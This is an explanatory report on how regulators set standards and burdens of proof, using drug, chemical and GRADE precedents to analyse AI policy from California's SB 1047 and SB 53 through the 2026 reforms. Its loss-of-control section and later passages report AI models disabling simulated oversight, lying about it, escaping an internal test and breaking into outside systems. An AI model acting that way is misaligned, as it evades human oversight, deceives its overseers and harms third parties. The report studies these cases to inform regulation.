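# Standards of proof in regulatory science and their use for AI risk

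## What counts as evidence, and who must supply it

Regulatory science is the set of methods that public agencies use to decide whether a product or an installation is safe enough to allow. Over decades, the agencies responsible for drugs, chemicals, food and nuclear power have settled on different rules about what kind of evidence counts, how strong it has to be and who has to produce it. Governments now have to set such rules for artificial intelligence (AI), where the evidence is newer and much patchier.

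### Basic terms

A hazard is something that can cause harm, however unlikely that harm is. Risk is the likelihood of a harm together with its severity, given actual exposure. A death cap mushroom can kill an adult, so it is a hazard whether it is in a frying pan or in a sealed jar on a shelf. The risk from the one in the jar is close to nil, though, because nobody is going to eat it.

The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before anyone may make a decision. For example, one household may eat wild mushrooms after a quick look at a field guide, while another wants an expert to examine each one. The burden of proof falls on the party that must supply the evidence and loses if it is missing. A household throws away an unidentified mushroom if the forager must show that it is edible, but cooks it if the guests must show that it is poisonous. The burden matters most when there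 is little evidence, and it alone decides the outcome when there is none.

Either rule will sometimes produce a false alarm, which means restricting something safe enough (such as throwing out a good mushroom), or a missed harm, which means allowing something too dangerous. A household that demands stronger proof of edibility will suffer fewer poisonings but waste more food. To reduce both mistakes at once, it needs better evidence, such as a more reliable way to tell the species apart.

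Evaluations by the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the cancer agency of the World Health Organization (WHO), depend on a distinction between hazard and risk, which are near synonyms in everyday speech. IARC's *Preamble* (2019), which sets out the agency's procedures, defines a cancer hazard as an agent capable of causing cancer, and a cancer risk as an estimate of the probability of cancer at some level of exposure. (Risk usually takes in severity as well.) IARC's expert groups judge only how strong the evidence is that an agent can cause cancer. They will identify an agent as a hazard even where the risk looks low in some settings, because low exposure may be widespread and because nobody knows the exposure of many populations. In 2019 the agency changed the title of its series to match, from the evaluation of carcinogenic risks to the identification of carcinogenic hazards.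 An IARC classification therefore indicates how sure the experts are that something causes cancer, but not how many cancers it causes.

IARC makes no recommendations about regulation, which it leaves to governments. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new drug, based on evidence the company must supply. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates pollutants, pesticides and industrial chemicals. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian nuclear plants. In the European Union, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) advises lawmakers on risks in the food chain, and the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) runs the system through which manufacturers and importers register chemicals and submit safety data.

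### How medicine ranks evidence

Medical researchers have worked out the most explicit answer to what counts as evidence. They use an evidence hierarchy, which ranks types of study by how far people trust them to show cause and effect. The randomised trial, in which chance decides who receives the treatment, ranks highest. Random assignment should make the treated and untreated groups alike on average in everything but the treatment, so the treatment probably caused any difference in their outcomes.

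Observational studies rank lower. In a cohort study, researchers follow people who received a treatment and people who did not, and compare them over time. In a case-control study, they start with people who have and have not had some outcome and look back at who received the treatment. Researchers do not assign treatment at random in either design. If doctors gave a drug mainly to their healthier patients, the drug will look better than it is, and statistical adjustment can only partly correct for that. Case series and case reports, in which doctors describe treated patients without a comparison group, rank lower still. Most traditional rankings put expert opinion at the bottom because it interprets evidence without adding new observations.

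Ranking evidence only by type of study has an obvious weakness, since a sloppy trial can be worth less than a careful cohort study. In the GRADE system (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), the type of study is only a starting point. Reviewers rate the whole body of evidence on a given outcome and can then raise or lower the rating. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research, has adopted the system. *Assessing certainty of evidence*, guidance from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), lists the WHO and Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence among the bodies that regard GRADE as best practice.

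Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 4*, set out how the movement works in a simplified version of the system. There are four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Randomised trials start at high and non-randomised studies at low. Reviewers then look for five kinds of fault, any of which can bring the rating down:

- risk of bias, meaning flaws in design or conduct that push the result in one direction
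- inconsistency, where the studies disagree with each other
- indirectness, where the people, treatments or outcomes in the studies differ from the ones in question
- imprecision, where there are too few data to pin down the size of the effect
- publication bias, where studies with unwelcome results never appeared in print.

Case series almost always drop to very low, because they lack a comparison with untreated people over the same period.

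Ratings can also go up, though less often. Reviewers consider raising the rating of a well-conducted observational study if the effect is large or shows a dose-response gradient, meaning that greater exposure goes with a larger effect. GRADEpro's *GRADE Handbook*, the fuller manual, lists both reasons. Some versions of the system also allow a higher rating if the effect appears even though the likely biases would have hidden it.

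Guyatt and colleagues make one exception to the ranking of evidence, for harms that rarely occur without the treatment. They cite a study of more than 97,000 people who had an outpatient colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Within 30 days, 1.64 per 1,000 entered hospital with intestinal bleeding and 0.85 per 1,000 with a perforated bowel. Hardly anybody suffers either in a given month without the procedure, so these figures are as trustworthy as those of a rigorous trial, even though the study had no comparison group and would normally rank low.

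This reasoning also applies to AI, though that is an inference, since Guyatt and colleagues write about health care. Voice-cloning fraud barely existed before voice-cloning software, so a single well-documented case is good evidence that AI caused the harm. Break-ins to computer networks were common long before anyone used AI for them, so counting the ones in which attackers used AI does not show how many would have happened without it.

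### Three groups of AI hazards

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) surveys the evidence up to December 2025 on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as chatbots and the agents that write software. More than 100 experts contributed, and an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations reviewed the drafts. The report makes no policy recommendations. Its executive summary divides risks into those already doing documented harm and those that are uncertain but could be severe. The chapters support a finer sorting into three groups, though the report does not use it: documented harms, harms with partial evidence, and severe harms with no record.

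Scams are the clearest documented harm. Criminals use AI to imitate a relative's voice or to fake intimate pictures for blackmail. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, people mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker 80% of the time. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. Americans lost $632 million to AI investment scams in 2025, according to Chowdhury (2026). AI errors have also led to medical misdiagnoses and mistakes in legal briefs.

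Nobody has a good estimate of how common these harms are. Bengio and colleagues point out that most of the evidence on faked content comes from databases of reported incidents, and that victims of fraud often keep quiet out of embarrassment. Regulators are commonly in this position, with a hazard that is beyond dispute and a risk that is poorly measured.

When Bengio and colleagues wrote, the evidence of harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks was partial. They found strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups were using AI. In November 2025 one developer reported an intrusion in which its models had done 80–90% of the work. But Bengio and colleagues knew of no real-world attack that AI had carried out from start to finish, and they could not say whether AI had made attacks more frequent or severe overall. A rise in recorded attacks might only mean that defenders had become better at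 detecting them.

By late 2026 part of this had moved into the documented group. Miessler (2026), in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, introduced a public tracker, *AI Hacking Incidents*, which collects published reports of attacks whose authors used AI or are credibly suspected of it. By 17 November 2026 it held 289 attacks:

| Year | Attacks in the tracker | Attacks in which AI did attack work itself |
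|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026 (to 17 November) | 177 | 79 |

The tracker classifies 25 of the 289 cases as attacks that the AI ran on its own. Press accounts describe similar attacks. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes hackers turning into "AI agent babysitters" while the models attacked sites. IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) reports that a single hacker used autonomous agents to breach more than 100 company websites.

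In the tracker's own grading, an entry is "confirmed" if the AI provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that the attackers used AI and has evidence such as server records or recovered prompts. Of the 289 entries, 146 meet this standard, and only 57 have reports from two or more independent publishers. The list includes frauds by fake video call as well as break-ins. It counts only incidents that people noticed and wrote up, so some of the steep rise may be due to increased attention.

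The 146 confirmed cases are enough to show that attackers use AI. They don't show how much damage AI has added, and the evidence on that is still partial. A figure like the one in CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* doesn't show it either, because the same gang might have managed an AI-linked attack without AI. The relevant quantity is marginal risk, the risk an AI system adds to what people could already do without it.

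Researchers have tried to measure marginal risk directly for biological weapons through uplift studies, which compare the performance of participants given an AI model with that of participants given only the internet. Early studies found little or no effect, but their samples were small and their participants may not have resembled real attackers. A more recent study found that a model without safeguards gave substantial help. Volunteers cannot lawfully or safely make a weapon, so researchers often set harmless substitute tasks, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. A GRADE reviewer would probably rate down results from these tasks for indirectness, and the small early studies for imprecision as well. (That is again an inference; Bengio and colleagues say only that the evidence is mixed.) Test scores are more striking, with OpenAI's o3 model outperforming 94% of experts at troubleshooting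 virology protocols, but they don't show whether a novice could obtain the materials and carry out the work.

Loss of control is the main severe harm with no recorded cases. Bengio and colleagues use the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. This would require systems capable of undermining human control, a tendency to use that capability, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. Some of the experts they cite think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others think loss of control is itself implausible.

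The evidence so far comes from laboratory experiments and argument. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" have switched off simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time lacked the abilities that loss of control would require. They made that judgement before the July 2026 break-in at the company Hugging Face. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #78* that OpenAI's models carried out the break-in after escaping an internal test.

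This ranks near the bottom of the medical scale for certainty of evidence. Very low certainty means that the true risk may be much higher or much lower than the current estimate, so a low ranking does not imply that the risk is small.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve from month to month, while evidence about their effects is slow to appear and hard to assess. Governments that act early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

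Waiting for more evidence risks missing a real harm, as in the mushroom basket example. Acting early risks a false alarm, but a government can also be right about a danger and still adopt a rule that does nothing about it. A higher standard of proof for the danger would not prevent that second mistake. A regulator therefore needs evidence that the hazard is real and separate evidence that the remedy works.

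Some of the delay is scientific. Tests before release do not reliably predict what a system will do in use, and models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use. Some of the delay also arises because developers keep private much of what they know about a model's training data, the safety problems that came up during development and the model's results in internal tests. An outside party that bears the burden of proof would have to make its case without that information.

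A few companies have voluntarily taken on part of the burden of proof. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had found no definitive evidence that the model had reached the company's threshold for dangerous knowledge about weapons. But it could not rule out that further testing would produce such evidence, so it released the model under stricter safeguards. Drug companies also run their own trials, but the FDA decides whether the results are good enough, whereas Anthropic set the threshold itself and judged whether its model had crossed it. This comparison with drug approval is an inference, not one that Bengio and colleagues make at this point.

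## Waiting for demonstrated harm, or regulating to produce the evidence

In 2024 California's legislature tried to make precautions of this kind compulsory. Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), introduced by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest AI models to put safeguards in place against catastrophic harm. It would also have set up a state board to oversee frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the most capable of their time. The bill's other main requirements were safety tests, yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down promptly (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Both chambers passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

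Much of the debate over the bill was about evidence. Critics held that costly rules should wait for strong evidence that AI adds to existing dangers. Supporters answered that some rules produce evidence, and that a government has more reason to pass such rules when it knows little.

### The case for evidence first

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, made the critics' case to Wiener in a published letter. She saw little scientific evidence that advanced models had led to mass casualties or new weapons, and said the bill largely ignored harms for which there was ample evidence, such as discrimination. She also complained that the bill tied developers' liability to guidance that nobody had written yet, because no standard tests existed for whether a system could cause the "critical harm" the bill was about.

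Documenting a severe harm would resolve the complaint about missing evidence but not the one about missing tests, because a developer can accept that a danger is real and still have no agreed way to show that its own model is safe.

In August 2024 Lofgren and seven other Californian members of Congress urged Newsom to veto the bill, which they said would create economic risks "with very little public safety benefit" (quoted in Government Technology). Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) took up part of the argument. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities, and he objected that the bill selected models by size and cost instead of by how people used them. But he also wrote that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe, so he was not asking for strict proof of harm. Senator Scott Wiener replied that leading AI researchers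 had helped to craft the bill, and he rejected any suggestion that it had no empirical basis.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues against this camp but quotes several of its members. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand the marginal risk of AI compared with earlier computer systems. He thought discussion of marginal risk was still mostly research questions and hypotheticals.

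Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University go further in their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024). They write that estimates of the probability of disaster from artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most mental work) are not meaningful, because no past data exist to calibrate them. They also reject the precautionary principle, the idea that a possible grave harm can justify action before there is proof. More research could in time satisfy Casado. It's less clear what could satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor before an unprecedented catastrophe happened, unless they would accept other kinds of evidence, such as tests of what a model can do.

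The most careful version of the argument for waiting is a 2024 statement by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen colleagues. They asked for strong evidence only before "highly committal" policy, so the standard of proof would rise with the size of the commitment a government makes. They also proposed four milestones: a classification of the ways AI could cause harm, research on the marginal risk of each, a classification of possible policies, and a blueprint that matches policies to conditions. Casper and colleagues find these milestones easy to agree with but too vague to use, because nobody could tell when the research community had reached one.

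People who agree on a high standard of proof may still disagree about which harms meet it. Lofgren counted discrimination among the demonstrated harms. Jacob Helberg, then an adviser at a Stanford University centre, said that there hadn't been "massive evidence" of AI discrimination and that rules against it were a solution in search of a problem.

Grozdanovski and De Cooman (2022) made a related complaint about the European Union's AI Act in *Of Hypothesis and Facts*, which compared the European Commission's 2021 proposal with the public consultation that came before it. Of 1,216 respondents, about 38% agreed that new rules should concentrate on "high-risk" systems and 27% disagreed. Only 22% endorsed the Commission's definition of high risk, and 63% gave no answer. Grozdanovski and De Cooman concluded that the Commission had based the Act mainly on a policy it already held. But a consultation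 mostly collects opinions, which sit at the bottom of the medical evidence hierarchy, so following the answers more closely would not have given the Commission the kind of evidence Lofgren and Casado wanted.

### Benzene and asbestos

American courts have made similar demands of agencies that regulate chemicals. The comparison with AI is an inference, but two rulings show how such demands can affect a regulator.

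In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene was known to cause leukaemia at high exposures, but OSHA had little evidence about the effects of exposure near the old limit. It relied on a general policy for substances that cause cancer, which was to set the limit at the lowest level feasible for industry when it knew of no safe level.

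The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in the leading opinion that OSHA first had to find that the existing limit left workers facing a significant risk. Proof of a hazard was not enough, because OSHA bore the burden of showing that a significant risk was more likely than not.

Stevens used two examples to explain "significant" and did not fix a number. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not count, while a reasonable person might well object to a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from petrol vapour. He added that OSHA did not need anything close to scientific certainty and could lean towards caution when interpreting uncertain data. Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented because he thought the ruling made workers carry the burden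 of medical uncertainty. OSHA then did the risk assessment and brought back the limit of 1 part per million in 1987, nine years after first setting it.

The asbestos case went worse for the regulator. In 1989, after about a decade of preparation, the EPA ordered a phased ban on almost all asbestos products under the Toxic Substances Control Act. A federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The judges accepted that asbestos was dangerous but found that the EPA had not justified its remedy. The law required the least burdensome measure that would deal with the risk, and the EPA had not properly considered the options between a ban and no action, or the dangers of substitute materials, for example in car brakes.

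The EPA did not use that power to ban another existing chemical for the next quarter century. In 2016 Congress removed the least-burdensome test and told the agency not to consider cost when deciding whether a risk was unreasonable. In 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile, the only form of asbestos that companies still imported.

Casado's test is closer to the asbestos ruling than to the benzene one. A regulator would have to compare AI with its alternatives, much as the EPA had to compare asbestos with its substitutes. An AI regulator would also start with less evidence than OSHA, which could draw on studies of workers who had breathed benzene for years. No such records exist for the most severe AI harms.

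### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues accept that policy needs evidence, but they argue that too high a standard of proof can stop a government from getting it, and that the evidence already available is biased.

Companies decide what to disclose. In February 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing Chat found that it sometimes produced hostile and threatening messages. Microsoft fixed the product but never published a report on what had gone wrong, so outside researchers could not learn from the technical and management choices behind the failure.

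Researchers also study what is easy to measure. It is fairly easy to train a model not to make openly hostile statements about a group of people, and to check that it doesn't. But the same model may still show subtler bias in the words and ideas it associates with that group. Standard tests can also measure the wrong thing. Casper and colleagues cite a review which found that many tests of harmlessness mostly tracked a model's general capability.

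A good safety record can mislead when the danger is a rare disaster. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper and colleagues cite those successes as one reason engineers neglected the warnings.

AI researchers come mostly from a few countries. Western work on fairness concentrates on race and gender, which is a poor fit for India, where caste, religion and language matter a great deal. Casper and colleagues also cite an analysis by Birhane and colleagues of 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019, in which values related to performance far outnumbered user rights and ethical principles.

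Casper and colleagues are most combative about money. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the top 20 organisations by papers accepted at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference, and they compare this with the tobacco industry's influence on health research. They present a statement from a doctor who told Congress in 1965 that action on smoking needed firmer evidence, alongside a passage from the 2024 letter to Newsom, and invite readers to guess which is which. They also note that five of the letter's seventeen signatories had business ties that were not disclosed in it.

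The tobacco comparison is weaker than it looks. The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, so anyone calling for more proof in 1965 was ignoring existing proof. Nobody had comparable evidence about AI and mass casualties in 2024. A signatory's shares in an AI company are a good reason to check the argument carefully, but they don't make it wrong.

The paper's proposals depend on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. They think it is a reason to adopt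 process rules, because a government that understands little gains the most from records and reports.

Mistakes also do less harm under a registration rule than under a ban. A company wrongly required to register its model does some unnecessary paperwork. (They defend using computing power as a rough trigger for such duties on the same ground.) A wrongful ban hurts everyone who would have used the model.

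In terms of the burden of proof, this is a halfway position. The developer has to supply information, but it does not have to prove that its model is safe before release. Casper and colleagues set out 15 objectives of this kind:

- a government institute that researches AI risks and evaluates systems
- nine duties on developers to register or document: registration of frontier systems, whether or not they will be released; intended uses and basic facts such as scale; internal risk assessments; independent risk assessments; plans to reduce risks to society; monitoring after release; security measures; computing resources; and shutdown procedures
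- two ways to make the documents matter: publication in redacted form, with full versions for the authorities, and a power for courts to compare a defendant's documents with those of its peers
- labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers, and timely reports of serious incidents.

In February 2025 they checked seven jurisdictions and credited the European Union with nine of the 15 in full and five in part. The United States had only the institute, though proposals there would have partly covered registration and computing power.

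The emphasis on documents has a legal reason. A company that writes down a danger creates evidence for anyone who later sues it, and lawyers warn their clients about this. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a case about a fire in a Ford Pinto, the company's internal communications about risk counted against it. A developer with no duty to keep records therefore has a motive not to write dangers down, or perhaps not to look for them. If all developers must keep the same records and courts can compare them, that motive weakens and careless companies are easier to spot.

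Casper and colleagues answer the objection that 15 duties are too burdensome by saying that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly committed to the heaviest ones, such as risk assessments and staged release. This is a good answer for large companies, but a weaker one for a smaller developer that has made no such commitment and has fewer staff to carry out the duties.

The other objection is that process rules are a slippery slope, since the information they produce may lead to lawsuits or substantive rules. Casper and colleagues agree that this happens. But lawmakers would still have to read the evidence and decide, and it would be odd to keep information from a democratic society because people might act on it. A harder problem is that most of these duties leave the developer to run the tests and write the report. Moses complains that companies' own risk reports underestimate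 threats and leave out important information. Only some of the 15 objectives, chiefly the independent assessments, would bring in anyone else to check the developer's work.

### What the two sides came to share

The two sides moved closer in 2025. In July the seventeen signatories of the 2024 statement, with three new colleagues, set out a much fuller programme. They acknowledged that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries had used uncertainty to hold off regulation, and argued that policy should speed up the production of evidence through evaluation before release, more disclosure to governments and the public, and monitoring of harms after release. They also wanted legal protection for outside researchers, who may have to break a company's terms of service to test its model properly. Most of this overlaps with the 15 objectives. This time the group declared business interests, such as Fei-Fei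 Li's position at the AI company World Labs.

They still differ over what developers should be required to do. Casper and colleagues would let governments require developers to assess their models and have outsiders assess them too. The 2025 group discusses incentives for evaluation before release, though it would require major companies to disclose more. It also still focuses on marginal risk, and prefers measures that would help even if AI added no risk, such as more secure software and checks on the sellers of biological materials. Neither side says how much evidence would justify a substantive rule.

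If-then commitments are one attempt to settle that in advance. The developer or the government agrees that if a model has a specified dangerous capability, specified protections must be in place. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, saw them as common ground after the SB 1047 debate, and the 2025 group recommends something similar. It gives an example from the writer Holden Karnofsky. If a model could stand in for an expert adviser on making chemical or biological weapons, its developer could deploy it only if a determined person would reliably fail to get that advice from it. People who disagree about whether such a model will ever exist can still agree on this rule, and if it never exists, the rule requires little beyond the testing.

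Transformer described three views on who should be in charge of these commitments. Companies could make them voluntarily, governments could force companies to write commitments and keep them, or governments could write the commitments themselves. Transformer preferred the second option, which SB 1047 also took. It expressed suspicion of anyone who called for evidence-based policy but would not say what evidence would change their mind.

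An if-then rule still needs a standard of proof for the "if". Anthropic could neither show nor rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the company's capability threshold. A rule that required clear proof of the capability would have left the model under the weaker safeguards. Anthropic chose the stricter safeguards, which would have been mandatory under a rule that applies whenever the developer cannot rule the capability out.

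### What SB 53 requires

After the veto, Newsom asked experts for recommendations. Li, Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, all members of the 2025 group, led the work. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), based its principles on "trust but verify". Wiener then expanded a narrower bill, SB 53, to follow the report, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025). Newsom signed the bill in September 2025 as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and it took effect in 2026.

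The Act places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These duties concern "catastrophic risk", which the Act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also result from one of a few causes, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

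| What the developer must supply | Main content | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, reviewed yearly | How it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and protects its models from theft | The public |
| Transparency report with each new frontier model | Intended uses, restrictions, a summary of risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played | The public |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Catastrophic risks from models the company uses itself | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
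| Incident reports | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State authorities |

Almost all of this is process regulation. A developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish its framework, breaks its own framework or fails to report an incident. But the Act does not set a level of safety that a model must reach before release or require an outside audit. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes the Act's provisions as "evidence-generating transparency measures".

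The Act also protects some whistleblowers. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who is eligible. The main protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who discovers a problem may not be covered.

This narrower law won over some earlier critics. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* calls SB 1047 heavy-handed and SB 53 a better first step. Other critics remained opposed. *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025), which legislative staff wrote before the final vote, lists Anthropic among the supporters and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, an industry association, among the opponents. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says a consensus is emerging around published safety frameworks,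 with laws or bills in New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts.

### The first year

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to put SB 53 into practice, presents the Act as a way to ease the evidence dilemma. The Act leaves it to companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The report finds that risks which were hypothetical before the Act passed have since become serious and documented. Models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

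They call the Act a critical first step and say California still needs a stronger system for evaluating models, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the work of developing better AI. They also treat some basic questions as unsettled, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a safety framework has to be and how officials should sort incident reports. The report discloses that some of the people behind it have since joined organisations with a stake in the answers. Cuéllar now works at Anthropic, one of the report's advisers at OpenAI, and another writer at the Office of Emergency Services.

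Some of the new evidence arrived outside the channels that SB 53 created. OpenAI itself disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to the state, the break-in did not meet the Act's reporting threshold. Under the Act, loss of control of a model must be reported if it causes death or bodily injury, and no one was reported hurt. The Act's reporting system was meant to collect early warnings, but most early warnings would not meet that threshold. Wiener told Pho that the state should have gone with his original bill.

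The gap is also slow to close. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that earlier drafts would have let the state's attorney general make rules about the Act's definitions. In the final version, the Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature change them.

OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the Act. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company wanted stronger cybersecurity and mandatory monitoring of models for serious incidents during training and testing. OpenAI said its new safeguards had brought great cost and delays to its research. Smaller competitors may find such costs harder to absorb, so the request could also help OpenAI keep its lead.

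Outside checks have taken longer to introduce than disclosure. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which lets California certify independent organisations to assess AI models, and another law that sets up a register of AI auditors. Moses points out that neither law requires developers to be audited. A company audited under SB 813 can cite the audit in court if it is sued over harm from its AI, but the audit does not settle the case.

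Later that month Newsom went further in *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). To justify the order, he cited apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI. He also cited AI agents that had defeated their developers' security and hacked other companies, sometimes undetected for months. He asked officials to study independent checks on companies' disclosures, auditors stationed inside the laboratories, a "kill switch" for frontier models and a wider definition of reportable incidents. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) noted that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

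The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November 2026. According to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the governor's announcement, they propose that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency and cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement. Both the cap and the shutdown power are substantive rules in Casper and colleagues' sense. Alondra Nelson, one of the four outside experts who advised on the recommendations, had signed the 2024 statement that highly committal policy should require strong evidence.

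The incidents of 2026 are direct evidence that developers can lose control of their models during testing, which supports the proposals on containment, incident reports and shutdown. The case for a cap on recursive self-improvement still depends mostly on forecasts, so someone who holds to Casado's standard could accept the shutdown power and reject the cap. The legislature has not yet acted on any of these proposals. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January.

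## Requiring trials before release, as drug regulators do

The kind of independent testing that Newsom's officials proposed in November 2026 would be a new legal duty for AI companies. The FDA has held drug companies to a stricter rule for decades, keeping a new drug off the market unless its maker's evidence is good enough. Congress built most of this system in 1938 and 1962, each time after a disaster.

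### How the FDA got its veto

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let federal officials inspect drugs already on sale and remove bad ones. It gave them no power to keep a new drug off the market, as Carpenter and Ezell point out in *An FDA for AI?* (2024).

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company released a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep throat. Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, recounts that the company's laboratory checked the flavour, appearance and smell, and the company then sent 633 crates around the country. Nobody had tested the liquid for toxicity. It contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and it killed more than 100 people. The FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover the rest. They could legally seize it only because the label said "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

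The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. A company could go ahead unless the FDA objected within 60 days, so the burden of proof was split between them.

The next disaster happened mostly abroad, where thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had refused to approve it for sale in the United States, where Salvador counts 17 affected births. Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962, which gave the FDA 180 days to review an application and ended the automatic approval of drugs to which the agency had not objected. The amendments also required companies to prove that a drug works, which went well beyond the safety problem that had prompted Congress to act.

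The proof had to be "substantial evidence", which the law defines as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, from which such experts could fairly and responsibly conclude that the drug has the effect its maker claims. FDA's draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) explains why controls are needed. Patients often recover without treatment or feel better because they expect to, and doctors who hope that a drug works may see improvement that isn't there. A comparison group separates these influences from the drug's effect, especially in a randomised trial where nobody involved knows who got the drug.

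To be approved, a drug must be shown to be safe as well as effective. All drugs have adverse effects, so the FDA treats a drug as safe if its benefits outweigh its risks for the use on the label. It can therefore approve a treatment for a deadly cancer with side effects that it would not accept in a hay fever pill.

### What each trial shows

A company usually tests a new drug on animals first and then on people, in three phases:

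- Phase I typically involves 20 to 100 people, most of them healthy volunteers. It shows how the body handles the drug and which doses are plainly toxic.
- Phase II involves up to several hundred patients. It gives a first indication of whether the drug works, and helps the company to choose a dose.
- Phase III usually involves between 300 and 3,000 patients and a comparison group. It supplies the main evidence of benefit and reveals the more common side effects.

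A Phase III trial on which approval depends is called a pivotal trial. The FDA often asks for further studies after approval, and it collects reports of harm for as long as the drug is on sale. (Where human trials would be unethical, as with treatments for nerve gas, it can accept animal studies of effectiveness instead.)

Trials would take far too long if every company had to wait to see whether patients lived longer. Many trials therefore use a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that is supposed to predict the benefit patients care about. Tumour size can serve as a surrogate for survival in cancer, and blood sugar for the complications of diabetes. The FDA prefers to see how patients feel, function or survive when feasible, but Carpenter and Ezell note that in some areas of medicine most or all new drugs are now approved based on surrogates.

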